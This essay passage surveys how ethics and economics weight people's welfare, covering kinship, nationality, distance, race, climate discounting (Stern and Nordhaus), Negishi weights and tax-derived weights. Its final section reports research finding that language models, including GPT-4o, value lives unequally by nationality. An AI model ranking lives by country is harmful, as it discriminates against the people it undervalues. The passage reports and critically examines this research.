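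The wife would presumably be no happier to learn that her husband had consulted his utility function. But Williams was writing about the man's motives as he acts. The stranger's family may still ask afterwards whether he acted permissibly, and he can answer without pretending that he thought about that at the time.

Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) suggests a possible answer. On his view, the reason to care specially about a friend or a daughter is the relationship itself. The reason isn't that she is cleverer or kinder than other people, because then a parent would have reason to love a cleverer child more. It also isn't the fact that the parent loves her, because a parent who stops caring about his daughter still has a reason to care. But if her weight w falls to 1, the formula no longer reflects that reason.

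This reason holds for everyone in the same position, so two people who cite their relationships are applying the same principle. If the sister had been in the boat, she would have had the same kind of reason to go to her brother in the water, and she can accept that the rescuer would have had such a reason to save a brother of her own. Two people who cite their utility functions may have only the arithmetic in common.

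The size of the discount is harder to defend. Many people would forgive a father for saving his daughter instead of two strangers, but far fewer would if he saved her instead of two hundred. Almost nobody thinks that he may kill a stranger to get her a kidney, although a large enough w would give that the higher utility too. A person's job may also matter. A surgeon may spend her own savings on her son, but she shouldn't move him up the transplant list. The rescuer was on duty, and the man she saved was a neighbour, not a friend or relative, so she had much weaker grounds for favouring him than she would have had for favouring a daughter.

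Evolution is sometimes offered as a defence of favouring kin. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how natural selection can favour costly help to relatives when

r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely they are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. As the commenter Perplexed claimed in defending a discount for "remoteness", the inequality helps explain why animals, including people, tend to care about their kin.

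If genetic relatedness (r) also determined how much people ought to count, saving one brother would be as good as saving four first cousins, and an adopted child would count as a stranger. Parents of adopted children don't accept that, and nothing in Hamilton's work implies that they should, since his inequality only describes which tendencies spread. Selection may also have favoured some hostility to outsiders, but people who dislike that tendency in themselves don't have to approve of it just because it helped their ancestors. An evolutionary origin doesn't count against caring for one's children either. The parent's defence was the relationship with the child, which a parent can cite without knowing any biology.

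### Compatriots

A person has never met most of her compatriots, so favouring them needs a different defence. David Miller and Robert Goodin each published an article on this in the journal *Ethics* in 1988.

In *The Ethical Significance of Nationality*, Miller argues that membership of a nation can itself give people special duties to one another. Members of a nation see themselves as belonging together, with a shared history and a common life that they expect to continue. He thinks ethics should begin with attachments like this, and doesn't ask people to derive each one from a principle of equal concern for everybody. The rescuer could say something similar about her town, where people have rebuilt one another's houses after every flood for a century.

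Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, starts from duties that everyone owes to everyone. People can often carry out these duties better by dividing the work. For example, a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor, who then has special duties to her own patients, though their health is no more important than other patients'. Goodin thinks that states mostly serve to assign responsibility for people in the same way. He also points out that states often treat their own citizens worse than foreigners, for instance by conscripting them, so the special relationship can't simply be one of greater concern.

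Both defences apply to everyone in the same position, since other countries have histories and governments too. They differ most over people nobody else is looking after. If a hospital patient's doctor has disappeared, another doctor can't refuse to help by saying the patient isn't on her list. Goodin draws the same conclusion about refugees and others with no state to protect them. On his view, the rescuer may give priority to her own stretch of river as long as the village has a boat. If the village has no boat, that reason for discounting the villagers is gone, and w should fall to 1.

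On Miller's view, the shared life of the town still counts for something when the village has no boat. But it is hard to say how much, and a feeling of belonging together isn't enough to show that it should count, since people have felt the same about their race. Miller can reply that fellow citizens share institutions and obligations, which members of a race needn't share. That seems a good reply, but it makes the defence depend on what people do together, so a newcomer who helped to rebuild the houses would have a stronger claim on the rescuer than someone who was born in the town and left. Special duties also needn't override outsiders' most urgent needs. The rescuer could owe it to her neighbours to pay for their school without owing it to them to let three villagers drown.

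### Distance

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is the best-known attack on discounting people because they are far away. Singer argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. He says it makes no moral difference whether the person is a neighbour's child or a stranger thousands of miles away in Bengal.

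Doubts about whether a donor's help will reach someone far away belong in the probabilities, and distance alone seems to give no further reason to lower w. Some philosophers disagree, including Frances Kamm, who has argued that nearness can in itself strengthen a duty to rescue. But anyone who defends discounting by distance would still need to explain why distance should matter to the person who is far away, since it is the same for her as for the donor.

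People more often complain that Singer asks too much, because there is always another stranger to save. Scanlon describes being "crushed" by the recognition of a clear moral requirement when he finds Singer's article convincing. Besides seeing how much good he could do, he thinks it would be wrong not to help when helping would take so little sacrifice. That thought is strongest when the sacrifice is small, and a contractualist could hold that people may reasonably reject rules that take over their whole lives.

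Harsanyi makes a similar allowance within utilitarianism. He doesn't want people to have to prove that reading a novel does more good than looking after the poor, so he gives some value V to being free to choose. If the best course of action would produce social utility W* and another would produce W**, the second is also permissible as long as

W** + V ≥ W*

This allowance, V, lets someone do somewhat less good than possible, but it doesn't grow with distance. If V is large enough to excuse her from giving up an evening for a stranger abroad, it also excuses her from giving one up for a stranger in the next street. V also does little to justify the rescuer's saving one life instead of three, because she was going out in the boat anyway. It would have to be worth two lives to excuse that choice.

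### Race

Someone who gives people less weight because of their race could defend this by claiming that those people are lazier or less intelligent. In *Racist Value Judgments as Objectively False Beliefs*, Clough and Loges argue that racist value judgements express beliefs that are empirically false. If so, these judgements can be factually mistaken, just like a belief that the three in the water were wearing life jackets.

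The easy part of Clough and Loges's case is rebutting claims about what a racial group is like, because the evidence contradicts those claims. They note that the genetic differences within the groups people ordinarily call races are larger than the average differences between them, and that social conditions explain much of what people attribute to race. A person's racial classification is therefore little or no evidence of his character. They also think that someone who keeps believing such claims against the evidence, knowing how much harm they have done, deserves moral criticism.

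Intrinsic racism, as the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls it, is a harder case. The intrinsic racist thinks that being of the same race is in itself a reason to prefer someone, so evidence of other people's talents or virtues doesn't change her mind. Clough and Loges reply that she still has to sort people into races, and since no empirical criteria do this reliably, she may be discriminating against people she would regard as her own. They also doubt that her explanation will stop at "I just don't like them." When people ask her why, she will usually mention laziness or some other fault, and those claims are false.

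Both answers seem to miss the main objection to the racist. She could avoid sorting errors by using an official register of everyone's race, however arbitrary, just as the rescuer can tell who has red hair. If she doesn't care what the people on the register are like, she has no false belief about their talents to give up. And even if one of the insulting generalisations were true, it wouldn't follow that a lazy man's drowning matters less than an industrious man's. Anyone who uses the generalisation to justify leaving him in the water needs that further claim, which can't be established by surveying how hard people work.

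Clough and Loges could reply that the further step is itself false. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, they hold that value judgements, like descriptive ones, have empirical content and that people can revise them in the light of experience. They connect the serious wrongs of racism with evidence about what lets human beings flourish. But that evidence is about how the victims' lives go, and a racist may accept all of it while caring only about her own group. A reviewer of their paper raised a related doubt, that the horror of the Holocaust must involve more than a failure to respect evidence. They answer that the perpetrators' case against millions of people was completely fabricated and that this is part of the horror, but they admit that the matter needs further analysis.

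Another philosopher, Jorge Garcia, thinks the wrong is a vicious disregard for people's welfare because of their race. That is closer to what the victims could say. It also explains why they would still have a complaint after any factual errors were corrected. Someone ranked low because of his race has as much to lose as anyone else. A stranger who is left so that a father can save his daughter loses out to a relationship that he would want others to respect in his own case, but the person ranked low because of his race does not. There could be a reason for some discount that would still hold up when stated to him, but none has appeared here, so nothing justifies giving him a weight below 1.

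False beliefs are still worth correcting, because many people who discriminate rely on them or hold other values that conflict with what they do. Clough and Loges describe a 2003 experiment in which researchers emailed more than a thousand Los Angeles landlords about advertised flats, signing the messages with different names. Among the messages that landlords answered, 89% of those from "Patrick MacDougall" got a positive reply, compared with 66% from "Said Al-Rahman" and 56% from "Tyrell Jackson". An economist could fit a term like Becker's to these replies, but Clough and Loges instead suggest telling people who value freedom that Tyrell Jackson isn't as free as Patrick MacDougall to live where he likes. A landlord who had thought of equality and freedom as rivals might then change his mind. One who wants freedom only for people like MacDougall can remain consistent, but he still has no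 justification to offer Jackson for turning him away.

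## Weights on people inferred from behaviour

An economist could use the Los Angeles landlords' replies to estimate how much less they value a tenant called Tyrell Jackson. A housing department that used this estimate as its own weight on Jackson would also discriminate against him. Few departments would do anything so crude, but economic advisers do infer weights on people from behaviour, usually from interest rates, incomes or tax schedules.

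Suppose the rescuer's town council wants a formula for sending out its boat. It hires an economist, who estimates w at 4 from the rescuer's logbook and uses that value in the formula. When villagers complain, the council answers that it didn't choose the number, because the economist found it in the data. His estimate may be correct, but the logbook records only what people with the boat did, and no villager has ever had the boat. The council also chose to keep treating villagers as the rescuer had.

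### The Ramsey rule

In climate policy, the people who have never had the boat are those not yet born. Cutting emissions costs money now, and most of the benefits come decades or centuries later, so the case for it depends on how much later benefits count. Economists usually work this out with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, writes as

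r = ρ + ηg

The rate r is how much less a dollar of consumption counts for each year we wait for it. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, people who receive the dollar later will be richer and get less out of it, and η measures how quickly its value to them falls. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. The term ηg therefore discounts only dollars. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, discounts people, because it lowers the weight of their welfare just because they live later, however rich or poor they are.

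In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. It set ρ at 0.1% a year. William Nordhaus of Yale, whose models had favoured modest cuts at first and sharper ones later, used 1.5% in the 2007 version of his DICE model. Welfare t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + ρ)^t, so for welfare a century away the two choices give

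Stern: 1/1.001^100 ≈ 0.90

Nordhaus: 1/1.015^100 ≈ 0.23

Nordhaus's figure implies that a harm to one person today counts as much as the same harm to more than four people in a hundred years.

The two men differed even more in how they discounted money. Stern's η was 1 and his growth rate 1.3%, which makes r 1.4%, a figure that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) contrasts with the much higher rates in traditional models. Nordhaus's η was 2 and his growth rate about 2%, which makes r 5.5%. If these rates held for a century, preventing $100 of damage at the end of it would be worth $25 today on Stern's figures and about 50 cents on Nordhaus's. Discounting people accounts for only a factor of four in this fiftyfold difference. The rest comes from their different assumptions about how much richer future people will be and how much less a dollar benefits someone rich.

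### Stern's ethics and Nordhaus's markets

The Stern Review argues that date of birth is no reason to count someone's welfare for less, and that the only ground for a positive ρ is the chance that humanity will die out before the benefits arrive. Its 0.1% is therefore a yearly risk of extinction, not a rate inferred from anyone's behaviour. At that risk, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century, so the review's 0.90 is the probability that there will be people in a hundred years, each of whom would count for 1.

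Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that the review's conclusions would not survive discounting assumptions that are "consistent with today's market place". His argument treats the economy as if it already followed the Ramsey rule. Economists can observe the return on capital and the growth of consumption, and a model that is supposed to match them can't combine just any ρ with any η. With a return of 5.5% and growth of 2%, for instance, the two have to satisfy 5.5 = ρ + 2η. Many pairs do:

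| η | ρ | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.23 |
| 2.75 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.5% | 1.65 |

Nordhaus makes the same point, that a low η requires a high ρ and a high η requires a low or even negative one. He rightly criticised Stern for combining a low η with a low ρ, which can't match returns like these. But the same trade-off means that market returns don't settle how much a future person counts. As with the rescuer's logbook, several functions fit the same record. The returns in the example fit a weight of 0.03 and a weight of 1.65 equally well, and at 1.65 people a century from now matter more than we do.

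It also matters whose behaviour the economist looks at. *Discounting Nordhaus* uses classical growth theory to argue that inferring ρ from market returns gives the social planner the preferences of capitalists, because the Ramsey rule describes their saving. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a different problem in a lecture, *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995): returns differ widely between investments. For twenty years the United States government required public investments to earn 10%, based on a study of corporate returns, and in 1992 it lowered this to 7%. Yet short-term treasury bills, which are almost riskless, earned an average of about 1% after inflation between 1889 and 1978. A benefit of $1 in fifty years is worth 61 cents today at 1%, and less than one cent at 10%.

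None of these rates reflects the preferences of people who haven't been born, since they don't save, lend or borrow. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, calls greenhouse gas emissions "the biggest market failure the world has seen". If markets leave out harm to future people, market returns are a poor guide to the weight those people deserve.

Market returns do matter in another way, because a dollar invested at 5.5% grows to about $211 in a century. People living then would be better off inheriting that investment than getting $100 in benefits from a dollar spent on cutting emissions. This reasoning gives each of them a full weight of 1, and Arrow accepts it whatever one's view of the ethics. But it works only if someone actually invests the dollar and nobody spends it or its returns before then. Arrow points out that taxes fall more on consumption than on investment, so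 much of the money for a public project would otherwise have been spent on consumption that leaves future people nothing.

Nordhaus also argued against a near-zero ρ from what it would require of us. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce output by 0.01% from the year 2200 onwards, for ever. He calculated that, on the Stern Review's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle today, which he thought was absurd. A simpler calculation, with an η of 1 and a constant population, gives about 8%, which supports his point nearly as well. Raising ρ to 1.5% reduces that to about 0.03%. A defender of Stern can reply that the loss would fall on an endless series of people, and that our inability to predict it with any confidence is a reason to lower its probability, not the weight of the people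 who would bear it.

Nordhaus added that a low ρ isn't the only respectable ethical position. We might hold that each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited, or that societies should do the best they can for the poorest generation. Unlike an interest rate, these principles describe what people owe one another, and someone born in 2126 could agree or disagree with them. But neither principle implies 1.5% in particular, and by his own account the first is compatible with a wide range of rates.

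Part of the dispute is about what the models are for. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, distinguishes using them to simulate how markets behave (the positive use) from using them to find the policy that makes people's lives go best (the normative use). A simulation needs a ρ that reproduces people's actual saving, but the policy that scores highest with that ρ isn't necessarily the best one. Lang notes that anyone who draws moral conclusions from such a model needs a moral justification for its weights.

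### Arrow's argument for favouring one's own generation

Arrow offered a justification of that kind. He at first sympathized with Stern's side, since he thought that living later is not in itself a morally relevant difference between people. But he couldn't accept how much a generation would have to save if it treated later generations impartially.

Suppose an economy's output is proportional to its capital, so that whatever people save raises output in every later year. Ramsey had shown that if ρ is 0, the best share of income to save in such an economy is 1/η. Arrow relied on estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which meant people would have to save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that ρ must be above 0, and tentatively suggested 1%. With an η of 1.5 and growth of 1.2%, r is then slightly under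 3%.

Raising η would also bring the savings rate down to a bearable level, without discounting anybody. If η is 5, people need to save only 20%. But then, when someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar would be worth only a thirty-second as much to them, which is hard to believe.

A heavy burden on the present is a reason to reject ρ = 0, but it doesn't explain what entitles the present generation to put itself first. For that, Arrow turned to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that morality allows people to give their own interests extra weight. Arrow thought that people have obligations to themselves as well as to everyone else, and that nobody is merely a means to other people's welfare. So each generation may aim to maximise

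its own welfare + k × (the total welfare of all later generations)

where k is less than 1.

This defence of k doesn't rest on the fact that people have it. A woman born in 2126 could recognise the reason, because it would also allow her generation to put itself ahead of people born in 2226. Defences of favouring one's compatriots are similar in that respect.

But Arrow's argument supports different weights from Nordhaus's. If k is 0.5, people living 100 and 200 years from now each count for 0.5. With Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, they count for 0.23 and 0.05. Arrow distinguishes us from everyone who comes later, but gives no reason to prefer people in 2126 to people in 2226. He cites a survey in which respondents made very little distinction between benefits 100 and 200 years away.

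Arrow thought that a constant discount rate could emerge from how generations respond to one another. No generation can control what its successors do with the capital it leaves them, so each must decide how much to pass on while expecting the next to consume part of it and hand on the rest. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this game in 1968. Under suitable assumptions, saving follows much the same path as it would if a single planner discounted everyone's welfare at a constant rate. An economist who inferred weights from this society's savings would find a constant discount rate ρ, although no generation in it weights people that way.

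In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen sets out and rejects Parfit's two objections to defending a standard discount rate in this way. One is that ρ would have to decline with time, as it does when k applies equally to everyone in the future. Mogensen's argument is partly about kinship. If we owe more to closer descendants than to remote ones, the weights can fall gradually, much as Perplexed's discount for remoteness did.

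Parfit also objects that favouring our own generation gives us no reason to discount grave harms. This objection seems more serious for climate policy. A generation that saves less leaves its descendants with fewer benefits, but one that burns more coal may flood their homes. Permission to look after oneself doesn't obviously cover that, just as a father's permission to save his daughter before two strangers doesn't allow him to kill a stranger to get her a kidney.

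A post on the blog Crooked Timber, *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), rejects the picture of a current generation weighing itself against future ones, because many people who will be alive in seventy years are alive now. With a ρ of 1.5%, a ten-year-old girl's welfare in the year she turns eighty gets a weight of 0.35, while her eighty-year-old grandmother's welfare this year gets a weight of 1. So the discount also favours the old over the young among people already here. Arrow's argument can't justify that, because the girl and her grandmother are both alive now.

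### Negishi weights in climate models

Some climate models also weight people by where they live. RICE, a regional version of DICE, divides the world into rich and poor regions and adds up their welfare. Since an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, moving income from rich regions to poor ones raises the total until everyone has the same income. Modellers didn't want a climate model's main recommendation to be equalising the world's incomes. Stanton quotes a group who feared that climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

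Modellers avoid this result by multiplying each region's welfare by a Negishi weight. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that competitive markets maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, the amount that an extra dollar adds to their utility. Modellers first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions and work out the marginal utility in each region and period. Then they run it again, using the inverses of those marginal utilities as weights.

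With logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, an extra dollar adds about 1/c to the utility of someone who consumes c dollars a year, so that person's weight is c:

| Yearly consumption | Utility of an extra dollar | Negishi weight | Weighted utility of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1/40,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The richer person's welfare therefore counts 40 times as much. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* describes the procedure as multiplying a policy's effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth. Moving a dollar from one person to the other no longer raises the weighted total, so the existing distribution of income is optimal by this measure.

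Suppose a policy would cost the richer person $11 and save the poorer one $10. The cost is less than 0.03% of the richer person's consumption, and the benefit is 1% of the poorer person's. The policy does about 36 times as much good as harm with equal weights, but it fails with Negishi weights because the $11 cost is more than the $10 benefit.

The weights are not evidence that the existing distribution is fair, because modellers choose them to make that distribution optimal. If the two people swapped incomes, modellers would swap their weights too, and the new distribution would also be optimal.

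Stanton objects that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also finds them inconsistent, because they count a dollar for less if it goes to richer people when they compare the present with the future, but the weights cancel this effect when they compare regions. The effect over time is the ηg term in the Ramsey rule, and it is a reason to spend less on cutting emissions now. She adds that most people who use the results don't know about the weights' effect, because modellers tend to describe them in technical language, such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital". Alan Manne, who developed another of these models, wrote more frankly that the weights could be interpreted as each region's "dollar voting rights".

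Some modellers defend the weights as a convenient way to calculate what markets would do. Lang quotes Nordhaus as saying that if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling normative properties. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it means the resulting carbon price is optimal only in a technical sense. A government that says the world ought to adopt that price needs another argument for it.

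Another defence is that large transfers between countries aren't going to happen, so a useful model has to rule them out. Lang replies that a modeller can do this directly, by giving everyone's welfare equal weight and adding a separate condition that no money moves between regions. The fact that governments won't equalise incomes then limits what policy can do without changing how much a poor person counts.

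Lang ran RICE with equal weights and no transfers. With one carbon price for the whole world, the best price for 2025 was about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. When he let the price differ between regions, it was higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions over time were 21% lower.

These changes are small compared with a 40-to-1 difference in weights. Equal weights make both climate damage in poor countries and the cost of cutting emissions there count for more, and the two effects partly cancel. Lang shows that equal weights can lower the single world price. They raise it only if poorer countries would choose a higher price than richer countries would. In his simulations, Africa would choose more than twice the price that the United States would, because it suffers the greatest damage from additional warming and has the fastest-growing population. He compares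 the Negishi solution to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight solution, roughly, to "one person, one vote".

A third defence relies on a theorem that separates efficiency from fairness. If governments can redistribute money freely, economists can look for the efficient policy and leave it to politicians to share out the gains. Lang replies that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on who has the money, because how much people will pay for cuts varies with their income. A modeller who has said that this redistribution won't happen can also hardly use the defence.

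### Weights inferred from a tax system

Tax economists sometimes ask which weights on people's welfare would make an existing tax system the best one available. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) cites Christiansen (1977) as an example of this "inverse-optimum" approach. The approach reverses James Mirrlees's theory of optimal income tax, in which he started with a view about how much people's welfare counts and worked out the best taxes.

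Suppose a small rise in the top rate would take an extra $1 from top earners if they carried on as before. Some of them will work less or find ways to avoid the tax, and the government loses 40 cents of revenue as a result, so it gains 60 cents overall. If the present rate is already the best one, those 60 cents must be worth exactly as much as the dollar was to the top earners. A dollar in their hands then has a weight of 0.6, compared with 1 for a dollar of public revenue. In general,

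weight = 1 − revenue lost through changed behaviour, per dollar of extra tax

If new research showed that the loss was 70 cents, the weight would fall to 0.3. If it showed a loss of $1.10, the weight would be −0.1, as though the government would pay to make top earners poorer. The weight could change in these ways without anyone in the government changing their mind. The method assumes that whoever set the tax knew how people would respond and chose the best rate given that response.

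These are also weights on dollars, not on people. A government could count everyone's welfare equally and still give a top earner's dollar a weight of 0.6, because it thinks the dollar does less for someone rich. Negishi weights instead make every dollar count the same, which requires counting people's welfare unequally.

Bas Jacobs, Egbert Jongen and Floris Zoutman applied the inverse method to Dutch political parties in *Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (2017). Dutch parties ask the government's economic forecasting bureau to work out the effects of their election programmes, so the three economists had unusually detailed data on each party's tax and benefit plans. They calculated the weights at different incomes that would make each party's plans optimal. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and a weight close to zero to the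 rich. The parties' weights hardly differed from those of the existing tax system.

A sincere egalitarian would have trouble defending a higher weight for people with middle incomes than for the poor, and the three economists didn't try to. They argued that political considerations are key to understanding the weights. Parties need votes, and many voters have middle incomes. This may well explain why a poor household's dollar counts for less in a party's plans, but the household could hardly accept it as a justification.

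Nathaniel Hendren found a use for inverse-optimum weights that doesn't require anyone to approve of them or to think the tax system is fair. In 2020 he estimated from American income tax returns that a dollar of benefit to the poor has about 1.5 to 2 times the weight of a dollar to the rich. He interprets this to mean that the government could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. A project that costs the poor $1 and gives the rich $1.20 is then wasteful, because the tax system could have given the rich more at the same cost to the poor.

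Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 that economists should choose the weights to express ideas about fairness. Someone with libertarian views, for example, might give more weight to people who have already paid a lot of tax. The best tax system would then have to be one where no small revenue-neutral change alters the weighted total. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) raises the question of why meeting this condition would be good. A utilitarian can answer that a system must meet it to maximise total welfare. Someone whose weights don't come from an overall goal needs another answer. As the title indicates, such weights can also lead to inconsistent comparisons between policies.

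### Language models' choices between lives

Researchers have also inferred weights on people from the answers of large language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a utility function that allows for random variation to each model's answers. To compare lives, they varied the number of people and their country, and modelled the utility of N lives from each country as a × ln(N) + b. On these curves, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The models they checked gave similar rankings when the questions were translated, reworded or placed after long passages of software code. Later work gives reasons for doubt. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that fitted functions correctly predicted 94% of new choices by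 seven more recent models, but also found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shift with the context in which people use them. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), models' inconsistencies follow patterns that random noise around a single ranking can't explain. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, similarly conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises models' numerical estimates of what people want, such as how much someone would pay for an item. Even if the ten-to-one rate were stable, it would only describe GPT-4o's answers, and a rescue service that adopted it would still have to justify the lower weight to the Americans it left behind.
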